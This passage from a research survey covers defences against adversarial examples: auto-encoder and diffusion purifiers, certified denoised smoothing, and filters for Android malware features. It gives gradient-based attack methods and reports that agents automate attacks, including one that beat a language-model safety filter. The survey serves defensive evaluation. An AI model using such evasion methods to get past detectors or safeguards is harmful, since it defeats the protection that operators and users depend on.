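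They suggest strengthening the filter with a vote among several auto-encoders, for example copies saved at different stages of training. When they replaced the attacked auto-encoder with a less trained copy, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered from almost 0% to 68% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 74% for SLIDE. MagNet's random choice among eight auto-encoders was based on similar evidence, and it failed when the attacker targeted many auto-encoders at once.

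The evidence for the score is stronger when it is used to monitor ordinary faults, where nobody is trying to evade it. Vacanti and Van Looveren tested it on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur, changes in brightness and similar damage. When the damage turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the average score was between 2.9 and 5.9 times as high as when the prediction stayed the same. An operator could use a rise in the score as a warning that, for example, a camera has gone out of focus and is causing errors.

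### How researchers test such claims

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that a defence come with a claim specific enough to refute. The claim should state the accuracy, the largest change allowed and what the attacker knows, for example 90% accuracy for changes of up to 0.031 per pixel against an attacker with full access. The guided denoiser's competition score doesn't meet this standard, but Li and colleagues' MNIST result for projected gradient descent does, and anyone with a stronger attack can check it.

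By 2020, designers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether the better tests had produced better defences. They attacked thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

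Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to search for inputs that maximise a loss that can be high even when the deployed system does not fail, so even a perfect search can miss inputs that break the system. The white-box test of the Alibi Detect method has this problem, because it maximised only the error on the rebuilt image, while the system's answer also depends on the score.

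They advise including a filter placed before a classifier in the attack whenever possible. If a step in the filter has no usable gradient, the attacker can run it normally but compute the gradient as if the step changed nothing. For random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Attacking an auto-encoder usually requires neither technique. They also warn that adversarial training with a weak attack will not make a model resist a strong one. This warning applies to Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 filter, which was trained on attacks of only ten steps.

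No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Five years later, two of the same researchers and three colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how far language-model agents could automate such attacks. They searched more than 600,000 papers and picked out 211 varied defences with public code, but only 46 of the papers had code that they could get to run after a few hours' work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those papers and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the code, 1,000 images to attack and a limit on how much it can change each image. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the attacked images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

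In the final version of the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model they name, broke 79% and 30%. The course versions implement published defences in code that is easy to analyse, so much of the gap must come from the difficulty of working with untidy research code. These figures are for models available by mid-2025.

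Carlini and colleagues' agent works in four stages. It gets the defence to run on an image, makes the result differentiable, tries a single gradient step and then extends this to many steps. In the first version of the benchmark, the best agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences and the second for 22. Most failures at the second stage came from components with no usable gradient. Auto-encoder filters rarely have such components, which may partly explain why nearly all the agents broke MagNet.

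More recent agents also design the attack method itself. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. When tested on two defended models, one of them a safety filter, the new attacks beat all the published ones. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known methods, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done by hand. *Claudini* proposes such automated attack research as the minimum standard for testing any defence.

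An agent's failure to break a defence is harder to interpret than its success. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, no model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated programming library. The agents spent most of their time calling functions that this version does not have.

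## Adding noise and then removing it: diffusion models and certified robustness

An attacker who knows exactly how a filter works can predict what it will do and design an attack accordingly. Some newer filters make this harder by adding random noise to the submitted picture before cleaning it. The noise partly masks the attacker's change, and a trained denoiser then tries to remove both. In one line of research, a diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps. This has worked much better than ordinary auto-encoders, though accuracy in later tests was much lower than first reported. In another, the system cleans and classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, which makes it possible to prove that no sufficiently small change can alter the answer.

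### From a denoising auto-encoder to a diffusion model

A denoising auto-encoder usually learns to remove noise of one strength. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, learns to remove noise of every strength, from faint grain to pure static. For each training picture x, the procedure picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the picture with random noise ε:

xₜ = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε.

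The factor α(t) falls from 1 at t = 0, where the picture is clean, to almost 0 at t = 1, where only static remains. The network receives xₜ and t and produces an estimate ε̂ of the noise. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖². An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture, because subtracting it and rescaling gives

x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − α(t)) · ε̂) / √α(t).

At any single noise level, a diffusion model therefore does the same job as a denoising auto-encoder, but people run it repeatedly. A single pass of either model over a very noisy picture gives a blurry result. A diffusion model instead removes a little of the noise, usually adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise, and runs again at a slightly lower t. Each pass settles some of the detail and the next pass builds on it, until the picture is sharp.

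A diffusion model resembles an auto-encoder but has no bottleneck that forces it to compress its input. Many diffusion models are U-Nets, like the guided denoiser, so detail can bypass the narrow middle layers, and every intermediate result has as many numbers as the original picture. Detail is lost to the added noise instead, which hides a faint stroke much as a short code would omit it. An operator can change the amount of noise without retraining the model, but can't do the same with the width of a bottleneck.

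### DiffPure and the choice of noise level

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a filter that adds noise to the submitted picture up to a chosen time t*, runs a diffusion model back from t* to 0, and passes the result to an unchanged classifier. Training the diffusion model requires no adversarial examples, and the experiments used models that other researchers had already trained to generate images.

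With too little noise, the attacker's change survives. With too much, the content goes as well, and the model may turn a cat into a convincing dog. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked pictures become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. They also proved that, with high probability, the distance between the purified picture x̂ and the clean one x is at most

‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

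where δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. This bound supports only half of the argument. It is lowest at t* = 0, when the filter does nothing and all of δ remains, so it warns against too much noise but does not prove that the filter removes an attack. The best level had to come from experiments. Accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

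For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, while the attacker could change each value by at most 8. The noise is therefore much larger than the attack in any one pixel. But the attacker's changes add up across all 3,072 colour values, and along the direction of those changes, a full-strength attack is about ten times the noise's standard deviation. The noisy picture still contains plenty of evidence of the attack, so the filter works only if the denoiser ignores that evidence.

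In the first tests, diffusion filtering looked better than adversarial training. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, against the filter and classifier together. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, the filtered classifier was 70.6% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra training data. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, the figures were 40.9% and 37.9%. On clean pictures, the filtered classifier was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 67.8% on ImageNet.

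In another of their experiments, a version that removed the noise without adding fresh randomness along the way was slightly more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 39.9% accurate under attack. Much of the measured protection therefore came from randomness. This is a possible weakness, because randomness can make a system safer or only make it harder to test.

### Two tools for attacking a difficult filter

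Some filters hide the gradient that most attacks follow. If a filter rounds every pixel to black or white, for example, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero, and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the input.

The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. In its simplest form, it is the method that Tramèr and colleagues recommend for such steps, which treats the filter A as changing nothing when computing the gradient:

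∇ₓ J(f(A(x))) ≈ ∇_z J(f(z)), evaluated at z = A(x).

The attacker finds the change to the filtered picture that would most increase the classifier's error and applies it to the original. This works well if A(x) is close to x. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, blurring and JPEG compression meet this condition, but diffusion filters alter even clean pictures too much, so the approximate gradient often points in the wrong direction.

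The second tool, expectation over transformation or EOT, averages the gradient of a random filter over N runs:

(1/N) Σᵣ ∇ₓ J(f(Aᵣ(x))),

where Aᵣ is the filter with the random numbers of run r. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of N, so 20 runs reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all the runs can itself mislead the attack. If different runs call for conflicting changes, the average may suit none of them. Their attack concentrates on the runs that look vulnerable.

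The weakness of BPDA affects a comparison between DiffPure and an auto-encoder. Nie and colleagues put each filter in front of a classifier that detects glasses in photographs of faces, and attacked both systems with BPDA and EOT. Accuracy under attack was 90.6% with DiffPure and 0.0% with a variational auto-encoder, whose encoder produces a range of possible codes for each picture. The auto-encoder hardly affected accuracy on clean faces, which was 99.4%, so it probably changed its input very little, and BPDA works best against filters that do this. DiffPure may well be the better filter, but this test probably exaggerates its advantage.

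Averaging also takes a lot of compute. One run of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 takes 100 denoising steps, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 runs per step evaluates the diffusion model 200,000 times for one picture. The amount of compute needed influences which filters researchers test. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) left one filter out of its adaptive tests because each evaluation took three diffusion passes. It attacked the others with BPDA, which may have made them look stronger than they were.

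### Better attacks on DiffPure

Computing the true gradient through all the denoising steps avoids BPDA's errors, but ordinary software stores the internal results of every step to do this and soon runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing those results. The method is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver introduces errors into the gradient.

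Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a simpler approximation, which removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and computed the gradient through this shortened filter. Under projected gradient descent with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.8% with this approximation and 74.4% with the adjoint method. Under BPDA, it had been 81.5%. The choice of attack also mattered. Even with gradients from the shortened filter, accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues had relied on.

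Later studies used checkpointing, which stores only the image at each denoising step and recomputes the rest when needed. This gives exact gradients with constant memory but takes about twice as long. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. Some used slightly different time points in the forward and backward passes because of rounding, and others averaged too few runs.

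The worst case was MimicDiffusion, a filter that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the submitted one only as a guide. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. Calculating how the submitted picture affects the result requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default, so the original attack had hardly any useful gradient. With correct gradients, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote over 128 runs. Only 2.7% of the pictures were classified correctly on every run.

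The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in several tests, all with changes of up to 8 levels. The two classifiers share a basic design, but WideResNet-70-16 is larger.

| Test | Classifier | Gradient | Scoring | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint method | One run | 70.64% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WideResNet-70-16 | Adjoint method | One run | 71.29% |
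| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | Shortened filter | One run | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact | Majority of ten runs | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 | Exact | All ten runs must be right | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WideResNet-28-10 | Exact | One run | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | WideResNet-28-10 | Exact | Average of 50 runs | 42.75% |

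The last two rows come from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026). Better gradients explain most of the drop from about 70% to the low or mid 40s. The 17.19% mainly reflects a stricter scoring rule, which accounts for an attacker who keeps retrying, as one could against MagNet's random choice of auto-encoder. This rule suits a spam filter, where nothing limits the number of attempts. A majority vote makes retrying much less useful to the attacker, but the operator must run the filter ten times.

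One correction raised DiffPure's measured accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack designed to handle the high memory use, randomness and unstable gradients of diffusion filters, had reported cutting that accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and scored its pictures over 50 fresh runs, accuracy was 61.57%. An attack that stops as soon as the filter fails in one random run may have succeeded by luck. Luck also affects tests that score a single run. Three repetitions of the same test on 60 pictures gave DiffPure accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%.

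When the attacker uses exact gradients, DiffPure no longer beats adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 42.75%, well below the 65.2% of the adversarially trained classifier in the original comparison. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 22%, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training. They used only 100 pictures, so the 22% could easily be off by eight points, but not by enough to put DiffPure ahead. DiffPure still has better accuracy on clean pictures and needs no change to the classifier. It also does much better than filters such as MagNet and the guided denoiser, whose accuracy fell to about zero under comparable attacks.

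A related filter fared worse. It uses an energy-based model to score how natural a picture looks, and moves the picture towards better scores in 1,500 small random steps. Accuracy fell from 54.9% under BPDA, an attack that approximates gradients, to 6.1% under an attack with exact gradients, so more steps and randomness evidently do not guarantee more protection.

Kassis and colleagues attribute these failures to DiffPure's assumption that the diffusion model's output always looks like a natural picture of the right class. The diffusion model is also a neural network, and it takes the attacker's picture as input, so an attack through the whole system can steer the denoising steps towards a natural-looking picture of another class. Nie and colleagues had tried attacking the diffusion model separately, by making its output differ as much as possible from its input, and found this less effective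 than attacking the whole system. That result fits the explanation, because an attacker needs the denoiser to make a particular kind of error, and a large error may not help.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not mask as well. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. The attack limits the change by a measure of visible similarity instead of a maximum per pixel, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table above. A filter can therefore keep some accuracy under the usual limit and still fail against other changes that people would hardly notice.

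### The strongest diffusion filters in 2026

The strongest results for a newer filter come from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. Instead of running the diffusion model back once, TARO repeatedly adjusts the picture towards a target. To form the target, it adds a lot of noise to the current picture and denoises it, which gives a coarse version u_c that keeps little of the attack. It does the same with less noise to get a finer version u_f. The target is

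u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

With γ = 1, the target is the fine version. Against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, γ = 1.5 worked best, which exaggerates the difference between the two versions. At γ = 3, accuracy under attack fell from about 87% to 56%, possibly because this also exaggerated what remained of the attack.

In the main test on CIFAR-10, which allowed changes of up to 8 levels and approximated the gradient with a single step, TARO's accuracy was 88.3%. When Wesego and Rooshenas computed the gradient through the full process, accuracy was 71.1%. A second version, which also uses a model of attacks trained on adversarial examples, scored 87.5% and kept about 90% accuracy against the smooth changes that had defeated DiffPure.

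These figures are much higher than DiffPure's, but they should be treated with some caution. The full-gradient test used 128 pictures and AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found much weaker than projected gradient descent against filters of this kind. The second version also loses one of the main advantages of diffusion filters, since its protection may depend on which attacks were used in training. DiffPure first scored 70.6%, about the same as TARO's 71.1%, but its score fell by almost 28 points as attacks improved.

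Tests of diffusion filters now often include checks on the attack itself. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests filters for AI agents that read web pages as images. Its attack uses exact gradients through the diffusion filters and averages over their noise. On 20 pages from a web shop, running the attack longer lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one filter and 15 points for another, so the original attack had stopped too early on the second. In another check, the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range, enough to turn a whole page grey. Accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Some of that may be lucky guessing, but the attack may also have missed changes that would have worked.

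The diffusion model in a filter must also suit the operator's data. Du and colleagues put a diffusion model trained on pictures of food in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy was 82.8% on clean pictures but 7.7% under attack. With a diffusion model trained on a broad collection that included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 90.4% on clean pictures and 37.9% under attack, close to the results of a model trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

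### Denoised smoothing: a guarantee from voting

All the accuracies so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. Randomised smoothing avoids this by proving a limit for every possible attack. The system makes many copies of the submitted picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Ordinary classifiers cope badly with noisy pictures, so the original method retrained the classifier on them. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser D in front of an unchanged classifier f. The system then returns

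g(x) = the class c that maximises P[f(D(x + η)) = c],

where each number in η is independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the system answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies of a picture x, with p above one half. An attacker adds a change δ, which moves the centre of the noisy copies from x to x + δ. We can find how far the attacker must move it before "cat" could lose its majority by considering the arrangement of answers that is worst for the defender.

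For any noisy picture x + η, we can compare how likely it is in the moved cloud and in the original one. The ratio of the two densities is

exp((δ·η − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²).

This depends only on how far η extends in the direction of δ. In the worst case, all the "cat" answers lie where the ratio is lowest, because the move then costs "cat" as much probability as possible. These points fill everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let a be the distance from x to that boundary. The share of the original cloud on the "cat" side is Φ(a/σ), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below s. This share equals p, so

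a = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

After the move, the centre is only a − ‖δ‖ from the boundary, and the share of "cat" answers is Φ((a − ‖δ‖)/σ). It stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than a. The system's answer therefore cannot change within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius R is about 0.32. At p = 0.99 the radius is 0.58, and at p = 0.5 it is zero. A larger σ increases the radius for the same p, but the extra noise makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p.

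The derivation does not depend on how f and D work, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker knows both completely. A poor denoiser only lowers p, which shrinks the radius. Kassis and colleagues cite several systems that use a diffusion model as the denoiser, including one by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues.

In practice, the system has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all of 100 copies give the same answer, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25. With 1,000 unanimous copies the radius is 0.62, and with 100,000 it is 0.95, so running a thousand times as many copies increases the radius by a factor of about 2.5.

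### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof shows that the answer will not change, but not that it is right. If the system labels a clean picture of a cat as a dog, it is guaranteed to give the same wrong label after any change to the picture within the radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the system gives the right answer and the radius is at least a given size.

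The radius also covers only changes of small Euclidean size. A change of size 0.32 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture is about 1.5 brightness levels per value. The attacks on DiffPure allowed up to 8 levels per value, which can add up to a Euclidean size of 1.74. Changing a single greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, so visible patches lie far outside the radius. Slight rotations or changes in lighting can also exceed it many times over, even when a person would still recognise the picture easily.

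The same formula can guarantee little about DiffPure at its usual setting. Its noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ of about 0.17. Even if 99.9% of runs agreed, a voting version would have a certified radius of only about 0.53, less than a third of the size of the strongest attacks in the tests. The evidence for DiffPure's accuracy against those attacks is entirely experimental.

The guarantee also requires the operator to actually hold the vote, with fresh noise the attacker cannot predict. It is statistical, so at 99.9% confidence the estimate of p may be too high about once in a thousand times. Kassis and colleagues object that certification takes thousands of runs per input and leaves out many changes that people would not notice. Both objections are fair, but within its radius the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can test.

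### Training a denoiser from queries alone

A denoiser for smoothing should do more than produce clean-looking pictures. The training loss in *Denoised Smoothing* has two parts:

average of ‖D(x + η) − x‖² + λ · H(f(D(x + η)), f(x)).

The first part of the loss rewards accurate pictures. The second part, weighted by λ, uses the cross-entropy H to penalise the denoiser when the classifier classifies the denoised picture differently from the original, much as the guided denoiser's loss does. Minimising the second part requires the classifier's gradient, which an operator who rents a model from another company does not have. Salman and colleagues handled this case by training the denoiser on substitute classifiers, but the results were clearly weaker than with full access.

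In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) instead estimate the gradient from the model's answers. They change one input number slightly, query the model, note how the loss changes, and repeat for every number. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so one gradient would take more than 3,000 queries. Using random directions takes fewer queries but makes the estimate very noisy.

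Zhang and colleagues solve this by putting an auto-encoder between the denoiser and the classifier. It compresses each picture to a code of 192 numbers. After training the auto-encoder to rebuild ordinary pictures, they keep its decoder fixed and treat the decoder and classifier as one unknown model that takes the code as input. They then need only about 192 queries to estimate the gradient with respect to the code, and can compute the rest exactly because they own the denoiser and the encoder. The guarantee comes from the vote, and the bottleneck mainly makes training practical.

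The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several radii. Radius 0 means ordinary accuracy on clean pictures.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained on noisy pictures | Full | 76.4% | 60.6% | 41.2% | 21.1% |
| Denoiser | Full | 71.8% | 51.7% | 30.2% | 11.9% |
| Denoiser and auto-encoder | Full | 76.0% | 59.1% | 38.5% | 18.2% |
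| Denoiser | Queries only | 44.8% | 19.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Denoiser and auto-encoder | Queries only | 72.2% | 54.9% | 35.5% | 16.4% |

With queries alone, the auto-encoder nearly tripled certified accuracy at radius 0.25. It also helped when gradients were exact, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to extra smoothing by the auto-encoder. The method was less successful on STL-10, a set of larger pictures with few labelled examples. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 45.7%, compared with 53.4% for an ordinary denoiser trained with full access, possibly because the code was too short for pictures of that size.

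Training from queries takes about 29 minutes per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set on one graphics card, compared with one minute for the ordinary denoiser with full access. The main training schedule of 600 passes would take about 12 days and, if every pass uses all 50,000 training pictures, nearly six billion queries. That is feasible for a model on the operator's own computers but hardly for a paid online service. The queries also have to return confidence scores, which the loss depends on. A supplier that hides its scores or caps the number of queries to stop oracle attacks would also prevent a customer from training this defence.

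### What repeated denoising costs

An ordinary auto-encoder adds one short calculation to each request. Nie and colleagues measured how much longer a single picture takes with DiffPure, using an NVIDIA V100 graphics card:

| Data | No filter | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.10 | t* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.055 s | 5.12 s | 10.56 s | 15.36 s |
| ImageNet | 0.062 s | 5.58 s | 11.13 s | 17.14 s |

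At the settings used in the main tests, the filter made classification 190 times slower on CIFAR-10 (t* = 0.1) and 276 times slower on ImageNet (t* = 0.15). At these speeds, a million CIFAR-10 pictures would take about 15 hours without the filter and 122 days with it. A majority vote over ten runs takes ten times as much work. Newer hardware, faster diffusion models and processing many pictures at once reduce these times, but the filter still needs many more network evaluations than the classifier it protects. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

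Denoised smoothing can use a denoiser that needs only one step, but it must run that step on every noisy copy of the input. With 1,000 copies, each request takes 1,000 runs of the denoiser and 1,000 runs of the classifier. If the classifier belongs to another company, the operator also pays for 1,000 queries instead of one.

Purifying only suspicious inputs can save time. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* does this for sound recordings, using a gate to decide whether each one needs cleaning. Ordinary recordings can then skip the diffusion model, but an attacker can also try to fool the gate, so the paper's adaptive attack includes the gate's decision.

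## Filtering the features of Android apps to catch disguised malware

Malware detectors usually take a list of yes-or-no features of a program as input, so a filter placed before one has to clean that list instead of an image. Drebin, a widely used tool, builds such a list for Android apps without running them. It reads the manifest, a file in which each app declares the permissions and hardware it requests, and searches the app's code for calls to sensitive system functions. In the list, xᵢ = 1 if the app has feature i and xᵢ = 0 if it does not.

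These lists are long and mostly empty. *DeepTrust* describes a malware-detection competition whose lists had 1,461,078 entries, though many researchers keep only about 10,000. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) examined 224,965 apps and found a median of 199 features per app.

Each feature is either present or absent in an app, so an attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless can only add or remove features. Removing a feature often removes something the malware needs, but adding one is easy, since an app can request a permission it never uses or contain function calls in code that never runs. The changes can be large because no person looks at the feature list, but the app must still install and work.

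Adding features to a malicious app can fool a detector because many detectors sum evidence. If the score is Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ and features typical of harmless apps have negative weights, adding enough of them cancels the evidence that the app is malicious. Herzog and colleagues show that the first layer of an ordinary neural network also computes such sums. Spammers could use the same trick more than twenty years ago by padding messages with words common in legitimate email.

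### A filter for six features

Suppose a malware detector checks an app for six features. Two are common in malware: sending text messages and loading extra code while running. The other four are common in harmless apps: showing a map, using the camera, connecting by Bluetooth and selling in-app purchases. The detector flags an app if it has more suspicious features than harmless ones.

The filter is a narrow auto-encoder whose code has only two possible values. It replaces each list with either 110000 (malware) or 001111 (harmless apps), whichever differs from the list in fewer entries.

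| App | Submitted list | Detector alone | Filtered list | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 110000 | Flagged | 110000 | Flagged |
| Malware with map and camera added | 111100 | Passed | 110000 | Flagged |
| Malware with all four harmless features added | 111111 | Passed | 001111 | Passed |
| Harmless delivery app | 111100 | Passed | 110000 | Flagged |

The filter removes the two added features because 111100 differs from the malware pattern in two places and from the harmless one in four. After four additions, the list differs from the malware pattern in four places and from the harmless one in two, so the filter deletes text messaging and code loading from the list, although the app still does both. Copying a harmless pattern works against this filter whenever that pattern has more features than the malware.

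The delivery app texts customers, updates itself while running, shows routes and scans parcels. With its two added features, the malware has the same feature list as the delivery app, so no filter that reads only these six features can handle both apps correctly.

### How MalPurifier learns to clean a list

In *MalPurifier*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023) placed a denoising auto-encoder before a fixed detector that takes 10,000 Drebin features as input. The detector has two hidden layers of 200 units. The auto-encoder's encoder and decoder each have two layers of 600 units.

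To create altered malware for training, the procedure looks for a list x′ that maximises

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²,

where h is the detector's response at a hidden layer. It starts from a random alteration, follows the gradient and rounds the result back to zeros and ones. The first batch of malware is unaltered, and the strength of the alterations rises with each later batch. Zhou and colleagues wanted this variety to help the filter cope with attacks it had not seen.

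Attackers have little reason to disguise harmless apps, so the procedure adds random noise to these instead. It flips each entry with probability 0.001, or about ten entries in a list of 10,000. Most flips add a feature, because most entries are zero. This is meant to teach the filter to tolerate harmless apps with unusual features, like the delivery app in the example.

The auto-encoder then learns to recover the original list x from the altered list x′ by minimising

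½ ‖x − A(x′)‖² + ½ ‖h(x) − h(A(x′))‖²,

with both distances averaged over their entries. The first term rewards an accurate list. The second rewards a list to which the detector responds as it did to the original, much like the loss of the guided denoiser for images. Zhou and colleagues call the training independent of labels. The loss does not contain any, but the procedure needs to know which apps are malware in order to choose how to alter them. The filter may therefore learn that certain kinds of alteration occur only in malware.

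### Results with and without attacks

The tests used the Drebin collection, with 5,560 malicious apps from before 2013 and 47,770 harmless ones, and the AndroZoo collection, with about 11,000 each of malicious and harmless apps from 2021. Zhou and colleagues ran 37 attacks on the feature lists. Eight disguised the app's code without knowledge of the detector, 12 targeted the detector alone, and 17 targeted the detector and filter together.

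The table compares MalPurifier with three adversarially trained detectors. PAD-SMA, the strongest of these, also has a second network for detecting altered lists. "Worst attack" gives the share of malware that each detector still caught under the most successful white-box attack.

| Detector | Drebin, clean accuracy | Drebin, false alarms | Drebin, worst attack | AndroZoo, clean accuracy | AndroZoo, false alarms | AndroZoo, worst attack |
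|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.7% | 0.51% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.32% | 0.0% |
| Trained on fast gradient sign attacks | 97.3% | 2.35% | 0.2% | 98.9% | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Trained on projected gradient descent | 95.8% | 4.01% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 3.54% | 14.9% |
| PAD-SMA | 97.9% | 1.70% | 77.4% | 98.7% | 0.90% | 40.4% |
| MalPurifier | 97.0% | 2.55% | 90.9% | 98.6% | 2.30% | 97.4% |

MalPurifier also trained in about 12 minutes, compared with six to eight hours for PAD-SMA. Its main drawback is false alarms, which rose fivefold on Drebin and sevenfold on AndroZoo. At a false-alarm rate of 2.55%, it would flag 255 of every 10,000 harmless apps. *DRMD* (2025) cites an estimate that an average company can review only 80 samples a day. The competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) excludes any detector with a false-alarm rate above 1%.

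Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the auto-encoder with other purifiers. Diffusion did badly, unlike in the image experiments. With the diffusion model and two other alternatives, accuracy fell as low as 0% under some attacks.

### When the attacker knows the filter

MalPurifier's white-box results look almost too good. It caught 95.08% of unaltered Drebin malware, exactly the same share under 11 of the 17 white-box attacks, and more under four others, up to 100%. An attacker who knows the whole system can check whether an alteration helps and submit the original app if it doesn't, so a competent attack should never raise the detection rate. The attacks tested were therefore probably weak. The filter may also have treated signs of alteration as evidence of malware, which would help only against attacks that leave such signs.

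One weakness may lie in how the attacks handled yes-or-no features. A gradient attack might suggest raising ten features from 0 to 0.4. Rounding each to the nearest whole number then cancels the entire attack, and rounding at random keeps only about four of the changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, designed an attack for such lists. While trying to fool the detector, it also minimises a smooth count of the changed features,

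Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. Each term is close to 1 for a clearly changed feature and 0 for an unchanged one. The attack then ranks the suggested changes by size, makes them one at a time and stops as soon as the app passes.

Better rounding alone raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended detector from 49% to 100%. The full attack evaded PAD-SMA 90% of the time with up to 50 changes and 95% of the time with no limit, although none of the 15 other attacks in earlier tests had succeeded more than 17% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used a different collection of apps and did not attack MalPurifier. Still, PAD-SMA was MalPurifier's strongest competitor in most of the white-box tests, and its failure against this attack suggests that those tests can greatly overstate a defence's strength.

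Zhou and colleagues report a more direct failure under a mimicry attack, in which the attacker alters malware to resemble particular harmless apps. MalPurifier's accuracy was at most 60%, and it fell further when the attacker imitated a larger number of harmless apps. The auto-encoder tended to turn the disguised malware into a harmless app, as in the third row of the six-feature example. This attack does not require the system's parameters, and it is not among the 37 attacks behind the headline result.

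### Editing the app itself

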